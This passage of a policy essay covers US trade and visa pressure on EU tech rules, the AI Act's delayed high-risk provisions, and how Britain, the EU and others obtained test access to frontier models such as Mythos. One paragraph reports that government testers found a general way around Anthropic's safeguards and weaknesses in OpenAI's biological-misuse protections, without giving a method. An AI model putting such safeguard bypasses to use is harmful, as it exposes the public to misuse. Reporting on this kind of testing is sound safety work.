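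The cost of retaliation usually falls on people outside the original dispute. If the Commission fines Google and the United States responds with a tariff on steel, German steelmakers lose sales and have a reason to complain to Brussels about the fine. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU steel exports to US plummet 30 percent after Trump tariffs* illustrates how much European industry could lose.

### Tariffs and trade investigations

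In a February 2025 memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (White House, 2025), President Trump promised tariffs against foreign fines, taxes and other burdens on American companies that were "discriminatory, disproportionate" or designed to move their money or intellectual property abroad. He also told officials to set up a way for companies to report foreign rules that hurt them. An American developer that dislikes a request from the EU's AI Office can therefore complain to Washington as well as to the EU's courts.

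The main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade negotiator, investigate whether a foreign government's policy unfairly burdens American commerce and, if so, impose tariffs or restrict foreign services. The office has used it against digital services taxes, which take a few percent of the revenue that large internet companies earn from local users. In January 2021 it found that the taxes of six countries, including India, Italy and the United Kingdom, discriminated against American companies (USTR (2021)). Its current cases, listed in USTR's *Section 301 Investigations*, include one on Brazil that covers digital trade, ethanol and deforestation.

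The United States has mostly bargained with the EU over steel. A trade deal in July 2025 set a 15% tariff on most European goods but left steel and aluminium at 50%. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer visited Brussels that November, Lutnick offered to deal with the metal tariffs if the EU applied its digital rules in a "more balanced" way (Corlin, *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees to soften digital rules*, 2025). Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, answered that the rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg, *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025).

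The Commission fined X two weeks later, and USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. According to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*, the companies USTR named included SAP, Spotify and Mistral AI. Mistral, the EU's leading model developer, could have lost American business because the Commission fined a social network.

The dispute grew in July 2026. On 21 July, 25 members of Congress asked Trump to open trade investigations into Europe's technology rules, according to Foo's *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (2026). Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own services in search results and stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its store. Greer said the fine was part of an "increasingly aggressive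 approach" that put transatlantic trade at risk, in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026).

On 24 July Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). In October the United States again refused to lower steel tariffs unless the Commission softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026). The steel tariff was still 50% on 1 December, when Trump was threatening new tariffs on EU goods (Euronews, *EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%*, 2026).

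### Visa bans and other threats

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would refuse visas to foreigners who "censor Americans" (Rubio, *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans*, 2025). On 23 December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner in charge of the Digital Services Act, and four other Europeans who ran groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. AP's *U.S. bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms* (2025) quotes Rubio calling their work "extraterritorial censorship".

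The US State Department based the visa bans on a section of immigration law about people whose entry could seriously harm American foreign policy, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Department of State imposes visa sanctions on individuals for alleged online censorship*. The European Commission (2025) condemned the bans and asserted its "sovereign right to regulate economic activity".

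Breton had left office more than a year earlier, so barring him did not interrupt any case. The bans are more likely to deter people who are considering regulatory jobs. The AI Office needs outside experts to test frontier models, and a young European researcher who hopes to work in San Francisco might turn down the work. The US government does not appear to have barred anyone for work on the AI Act so far.

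American agencies can also make it risky for companies to comply with foreign rules. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned more than a dozen technology companies by letter that weakening Americans' privacy or censoring their speech to satisfy European or British law might violate American consumer law. A company that would otherwise apply an EU rule worldwide to avoid the cost of a second version of its product now has to consider whether doing so could get it sued in the United States.

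Some threats have involved defence and energy. In 2024 JD Vance, then a candidate for vice president, suggested that American support for NATO should depend on how Europe treated free speech on platforms such as X. In October 2025 the American and Qatari energy ministers warned European leaders that a directive on companies' human rights and environmental duties could endanger gas supplies. The EU narrowed the directive that winter, but the French and German leaders had also wanted it narrowed.

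### The AI Act as a target

American officials have criticised the EU's AI Act, but they have aimed their strongest measures at other laws. Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" of AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. That spring, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. Steptoe's *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* concludes that US officials are most concerned about the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. As of early December 2026, the US does not appear to have taken any trade measure against the AI Act.

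This may be because the Commission had not announced any fine under the Act. A fine on an American developer would easily fall under Trump's memorandum. A request for a model's weights might too, because Trump told officials to consider any foreign policy that "could require a United States company to jeopardize its intellectual property". Greer has already called the Commission's recent demands on Google's search service and Android operating system "a de facto forced technology transfer".

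### Whether the rules discriminate

According to Eunews (2025), Greer mainly objects that the EU often sets its thresholds so that they apply almost only to American companies. He also says the July 2025 trade deal promised fair treatment for American digital companies (Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025)). ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, accepts that countries may regulate their digital markets but wants them to do so evenhandedly. It quotes Trump's claim that such rules give China's largest technology companies "a complete pass".

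The EU responds that its rules are the same for every company in its market, wherever the company comes from. Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič told Lutnick and Greer this in Brussels.

Trump's claim about China is wrong. The DMA's strictest duties cover ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as well as Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Booking. Ireland's privacy regulator also fined TikTok €530 million in 2025. Greer is right that most of the companies are American, but any size threshold would have this result because most of the largest platforms are American. To show discrimination, he would need evidence that lawmakers chose the threshold to spare European rivals.

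The United States could also complain that the EU's AI Act discriminates against American companies, since the Act's duties for systemic risk fall mostly on American and Chinese developers. California's SB 53 weakens that complaint, because it also uses a compute threshold and covers nearly the same American companies, and California had no apparent reason to favor European developers such as Mistral.

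### Laws against obeying foreign orders

A home government can also forbid its companies to obey a foreign rule. China adopted several measures of this kind in 2021:

- The Ministry of Commerce's blocking rules let it order companies not to comply with a foreign law that wrongly stops Chinese companies from trading with a third country. A company that loses money because another one complied can sue it in a Chinese court.
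- The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets the government refuse visas and freeze assets in response to foreign sanctions, and lets companies sue anyone who carries out a discriminatory foreign measure against them.
- The Data Security Law forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval.

China's commerce ministry has already used the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law as a threat in a dispute over AI chips. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. The ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out this policy might be breaking the sanctions law. A cloud company with customers in both countries could therefore be punished by the US for using the chips or by China for refusing them.

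The data law could protect a developer such as DeepSeek from a European inquiry. If the AI Office asked for training records kept in Hangzhou, DeepSeek could reply that it needed Beijing's permission to send them.

Laws that forbid companies to comply with foreign rules often fail when a company has more to lose abroad than at home. The EU has had such a "blocking" law since 1996, and in 2018 it extended the law to renewed American sanctions on Iran. Total and Siemens pulled back from Iran anyway, because the American market was worth far more to them. A Chinese AI developer with few foreign customers would obey its home government instead.

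China has also put pressure on foreign governments by withholding supplies. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned that they would run out of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, within two months of issuing it. By then, a trade truce between Washington and Beijing had helped to restart exports.

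### Why the EU delayed its high-risk rules

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, is the most likely example of American pressure changing the AI Act. It postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the rules for general-purpose models in force.

Some evidence points to pressure from Washington. The Financial Times reported in early November that the European Commission had been discussing changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, went through the proposal with Lutnick and Greer five days after publishing it, according to Mexico Business News' *US-EU Trade Talks Link Steel Tariffs to EU Tech Rules*. American technology companies and lobby groups supported the delay (razomua.media's *U.S. demands EU loosen digital rules in exchange for lifting tariffs*).

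But Europeans had their own reasons for the delay. Companies need technical standards to show that high-risk systems, such as hiring software, meet the law. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline, and the European Commission cited the lack of standards and other support tools as its reason. National governments were late too. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement, a step due the previous August, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

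In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Airbus and Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause in the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on Europe's economy had shaped the Commission's plans, called for a halt to the high-risk rules. The French and German leaders backed a one-year delay the day before the Commission published its proposal.

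The EU's choice of which rules to postpone is the best evidence of why it postponed them. The high-risk rules, which it delayed, bind many European banks, employers and manufacturers, while the rules for general-purpose models fall mainly on American developers. If the Commission had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would have delayed the rules for models. Instead, it let them start in August 2025, six days after agreeing the trade deal. It gained its powers to enforce them a year later, nine days after Trump announced his investigation. The omnibus also added a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, as Grok had done in January.

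The availability of guidance explains the EU's choice to delay only the high-risk rules better than European lobbying does, since the companies had also asked to delay the rules for general-purpose models. Developers of those models had a finished code of practice to follow, whereas companies with high-risk systems had no finished standards. The EU would probably have delayed the high-risk rules without American pressure, although the pressure may have made the decision easier to defend.

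American pressure seems to have had more effect on the timing of particular cases. In September 2025, according to press reports, Šefčovič delayed a €2.95 billion competition fine on Google while the United States was deciding whether to cut tariffs on European cars, and the Commission imposed the fine a few days later. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes Greer saying in April 2026 that the Commission was discussing the DMA with him "really for the first time ever". Outsiders cannot count the cases the Commission decided not to open, so they cannot measure the full effect of this pressure.

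Public threats may also backfire. CEPA's *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules* reports that many people in Brussels already doubt that regulation helps innovation, but that leaders must avoid appearing to give in to Washington. An official who wanted to soften the DMA for European reasons would find it harder while Trump was demanding it.

### Canada's digital services tax

Canada gave in much faster. Its digital services tax took 3% of the revenue that the largest internet companies earned from Canadian users. The first payments, covering revenue since 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Two days later Canada announced that it would drop the tax, and the talks resumed.

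Canada's digital services tax would have raised little compared with the trade Canada risked by keeping it. The parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. Canada sells the United States more than C$500 billion of goods a year, about three-quarters of its goods exports. Losing 1% of those sales to a tariff would have cost Canadian exporters more than three times the tax's expected annual revenue. The EU sends only about a fifth of its exports outside the bloc to the United States, so refusing US demands puts a smaller share of its exports at risk.

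Governments can also drop a tax more easily than a regulation. Canada's finance minister could stop collecting the money while parliament arranged the repeal. The European Commission can enforce the AI Act leniently against a company, but changing the Act takes a vote in the European Parliament and the agreement of most national governments.

Canada got little in return for giving up its digital services tax, and on 1 August 2025 Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%. Other governments have been slower to give up their taxes. Britain still had its tax in December 2025, when the United States suspended a technology agreement between the two countries, partly over the tax (GMF's *Competitiveness Check*). France has kept the 3% tax it introduced in 2019, although Trump threatened in June 2026 to put a 100% tariff on French wine (Feng 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*).

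CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine* finds that American pressure meets more resistance in larger markets with more developed regulatory plans. In September 2025, while the United States was investigating Brazil's digital trade policies, the Brazilian government sent its Congress a bill with duties similar to those in the EU's Digital Markets Act. South Korea was more cautious and promised in its trade deal with the United States not to discriminate against American companies in digital policy. Its AI law still took effect, but the fines are so small that Washington had little reason to object.

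## How other countries get access to frontier models

A government that wants to avoid a dispute with Washington over regulation can instead ask a developer to let it test a model before release. Government researchers usually test the model over the internet, without receiving the weights, and tell the developer what they found. The developer then decides what to fix.

Access for testing can give a government influence without a law, because a developer would normally rather fix a dangerous flaw than have a government report it publicly later. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that British and American government testers had found a general way around its safeguards, and that it had redesigned part of its defences in response. OpenAI reported the same month that the British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Both accounts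 come from the companies, which chose what to fix and what to publish.

### Britain's tests of Mythos

The British testers work for the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. No law lets it demand access to a model. As Ritchie and colleagues point out, Britain lacks both America's direct influence over the AI industry and the EU's power over its market, so the institute depends on developers to give access voluntarily.

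Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first version of the hacking model that the US government later restricted, on 7 April 2026. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a small group of mostly American organisations so that they could repair their software before hackers had similar tools. The UK's AI Security Institute also got access. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated network, which it did in three of ten attempts.

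A month later the institute tested a newer version. It completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second attack, which no model had done before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). British officials could therefore measure how quickly the danger was growing, while officials in Brussels had to rely on what Anthropic and the institute published.

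### The European Union's five months of talks

The European Commission spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. It could not yet enforce its law, because its powers over frontier models began only on 2 August. On 11 May, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there had been "like four or five meetings with the company" (Schaefer 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). Washington opposed giving the model to more organisations at the time.

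George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the European Commission that week to offer a rival model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI also offered the model to European businesses and national governments, along with briefings from its engineers. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, describes competitors positioning themselves as alternatives to Anthropic.

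At the end of May, Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco. The following weekend, the company told them that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA first had to agree terms and set up a secure way to use Mythos. It was still doing so on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models.

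Reports differ on what the EU lost that day. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA among the organisations the order cut off. But an ENISA official had said earlier in the month that the agency did not have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU probably lost an agreement rather than a model it was already using. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the older preview version.

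The Commission then had to negotiate with the White House as well as with Anthropic. Although Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the order on 30 June, Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations for some time, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, five months after Anthropic announced the first version. The agency may use it only for defence, and it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra faster, within about a week of its release on 3 September.

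### Whether the AI Act opened the door

The timing suggests that the AI Act helped ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, get access to Mythos 5. In the spring Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. ENISA got the model about five weeks after that rule took effect. Anthropic had a reason to agree to a limited test by the agency if the alternative was a formal demand from the regulator.

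But Anthropic had already agreed in principle in June, before the Commission could demand anything, and the American order explains at least part of the delay after that. The Commission has not said whether its new powers made a difference, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission's AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the AI Act's rules for models, and it does not appear to have used its power under Article 92 on Mythos.

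Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said how the safeguards are set on the copy of the model that ENISA received, but a model that refuses most hacking requests will look much safer in a test than the same model with its safeguards off.

### Why Britain got access first

The table shows when each side could test four of the models.

| Model | Britain's AI Security Institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
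| Mythos Preview, April | Tested it in April | No access in April or May |
| Mythos 5, June | Had tested it by August | Began testing by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No access before release | No access as of 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Tested it before release | Access within about a week of release |

Britain probably had a head start in April because its institute was skilled and discreet. The institute had measured models' hacking abilities since 2023 and had worked with companies before. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, suggested that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, with as little bureaucracy and risk of leaks as possible. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity". After Anthropic offered ENISA the model, the agency still had to build a secure way to use it.

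OpenAI's offer shows that the AI Office's short record was not an absolute barrier, since the office was just as unknown to OpenAI. But OpenAI had less to lose, because a leak of Anthropic's model would have been worse. The British institute found in May that the newer Mythos outperformed GPT-5.5. OpenAI also stood to gain goodwill in Brussels while Anthropic was unpopular there.

Timing also helped Britain, which got Mythos before the White House took a close interest in who had the model. After that, British expertise mattered much less. In June the prime minister's office asked for an exemption from the export order and was told there was "zero chance".

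Before releasing Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic gave it to comparable American organisations but not to the British institute (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). The company gave no reason. British officials suspected that it was falling into line with the Trump administration.

The next case has better evidence of American involvement. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Britain tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so if the official is right, American officials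 must have reviewed that model very quickly or made an exception.

The US administration dropped its request to stop British testers from receiving American models before release within three weeks, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report in The Straits Times. The testers could receive the models again, but the episode showed that a request from Washington was enough to stop their access.

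### The G7's "trusted partners" scheme

The leaders of the G7 group of large democracies met in Évian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June, three days after the order against Anthropic. Several delegations asked Lutnick about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners". Diplomats said these could be countries or companies (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*).

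At a closed lunch with President Trump and other leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. According to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026), Canada supported the idea, but nothing binding came of it. In a joint statement, the leaders promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI (B.T., *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026). The G7 has no formal powers, so even a firmer promise would have depended on the US government keeping it.

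Nine days later, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" for a list of only American organisations. After he lifted the order, Anthropic said it was working with the government to add foreign organisations, according to Chatham House. CNBC reported that summer that the government now had to approve Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists, although a White House official said it did not "provide approvals for AI releases" (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

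The G7 countries do not appear to have published an access scheme by early December. ENISA's access came from separate talks. Foreign organisations can get the strongest models, but they have no published criteria to meet and nobody to appeal to if refused.

Organisations outside Glasswing miss out on a valuable way to find software flaws. Donny Greenberg, an Anthropic employee, told the European Parliament in July that Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities in the first month (White, in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*). A European bank outside the scheme has to rely on others to find the flaws in its software before attackers do.

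### Pooling markets

Countries without a frontier developer want a reliable supply of good models and some say in how safe those models are. A few can bargain for these because they host data centres or control part of the chip supply chain. The rest need other strategies, and a strategy that improves safety may not make supply more reliable.

One strategy is to bargain as a group. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney argued that middle powers must act together because the great powers can dictate terms to each of them separately. On AI, he wanted democracies to cooperate so they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies.

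Suppose a developer with $50 billion of revenue earns 0.5% of it, or $250 million, in a country like Norway, and would lose 30 cents of profit for each dollar of sales it gave up. Norway could threaten it with a loss of $75 million a year, and the developer would leave if meeting Norway's rules cost more than that. If ten countries of that size shared one set of rules, they could threaten a loss of $750 million a year, while the developer's paperwork would stay about the same.

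The EU already sets market rules as a group, and Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt most of them without a vote. Starting such a group from nothing is much harder because each member has its own trade with the United States to protect. Canada dropped its digital services tax within two days when Trump threatened that trade.

A government also cannot easily threaten to ban a model while asking for access to it. The Commission spent months trying to get Mythos for ENISA, which made any threat to shut Anthropic out of Europe less believable. And no foreign government could have used the size of its market to keep Fable 5 running on 12 June, because Anthropic was obeying its home government.

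### Shared testing institutes

Testing models costs much less than training them. Britain started the predecessor of its institute with £100 million in 2023, about as much as Anthropic spent on short-term compute every two or three days in the third quarter of 2026. Several small countries could afford one good institute between them, and a developer would then deal with one set of testers instead of one for each country. Chatham House wants countries to build on the UN's new dialogue on AI with more cooperation between regions and middle powers, and the UN to promote shared evidence about AI's risks.

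Nine national governments and the EU met in San Francisco in November 2024 to launch a network of safety institutes, and its members have run tests together. The first used Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that they could test without anyone's permission. The EU is also working on a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, and a "blueprint" for organising access to advanced models.

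Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, doubts that this can last. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a network of foreign institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should therefore make independent testing mandatory.

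Washington's quick reversal in October counts a little against McBride's argument. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, which gives American officials a reason to let it continue. Newton-Rex's remedy, compulsory testing, would help only a government with a large market. If Britain alone required testing, a developer could delay its British release, and if Washington forbade the test, the developer would have to delay it.

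A shared institute would also need all its members to keep its secrets. Anthropic's caution with the EU suggests that developers would share less with a ten-country institute than with Britain's, at least until it had its own track record.

### Purchasing contracts with conditions

Governments that buy AI for hospitals, schools and offices can put conditions in the contract. They might require the supplier to share test results, give notice before withdrawing a model or help the customer switch to another one. The EU has published template clauses for public buyers, covering matters such as documentation and audits. Long-term government contracts are also part of Leicht's plan for attracting developers' business.

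In the clearest test of such conditions, Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions, even though its agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. At its third-quarter rate, the company brings in $100 million, the most the agreement would average per year, in about 13 hours. Most governments would be offering less.

Contracts work better for smaller matters. Developers compete for public customers, so a health ministry could probably get notice periods and audit rights by having several bid. It could not get a promise to keep a model running in defiance of an American order. It could ask for compensation instead, but a developer's lawyers would want to exclude shutdowns ordered by a government, which are the ministry's main worry.

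The safest contract clause may be one that lets the customer leave. If a hospital keeps its records and software in a form that works with several models, it can recover from losing one of them in days rather than months.

### Building models at home

After the June order, French leaders called on the government to speed up its support for Mistral AI. The argument for a home-built model is that no foreign government can order its developer to switch it off. Sandro Gozi, a French member of the European Parliament, had said in May that Europe could not depend on companies or decisions outside Europe to understand its own weaknesses.

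The obvious objection to a country training its own model is cost. Leicht pointed out that a single Anthropic project would have far more chips than the EU's entire public stock of AI computing. The country would still need American permission for many of the chips. For cyberdefence, a weaker model can also be a poor substitute because attackers may be using the best one.

Other countries can build and run small models themselves. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model whose larger version has 70 billion weights. Stored at one byte each, the weights fit on a single Nvidia H100 GPU, so a clinic in Geneva could run the model in its own building. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is far more capable but has 40 times as many weights.

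Other countries adapt models that others have trained. AI Singapore, a national research programme, used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen for a version of its model for South-East Asian languages. This costs a tiny fraction of training a model from scratch, and Alibaba cannot withdraw the copy. During the G7 summit China's top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts that offer with the American debate over who should be given access. Governments that accept China's offer would still depend on Chinese developers to publish the next version, which Beijing could prevent.

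A domestic model can help a government regulate foreign developers even if it is not the best. If European companies could switch to Mistral without losing much, the European Commission could credibly threaten to take an American model off the market. The developer would also lose more from a ban, because customers who had moved to Mistral might not come back.
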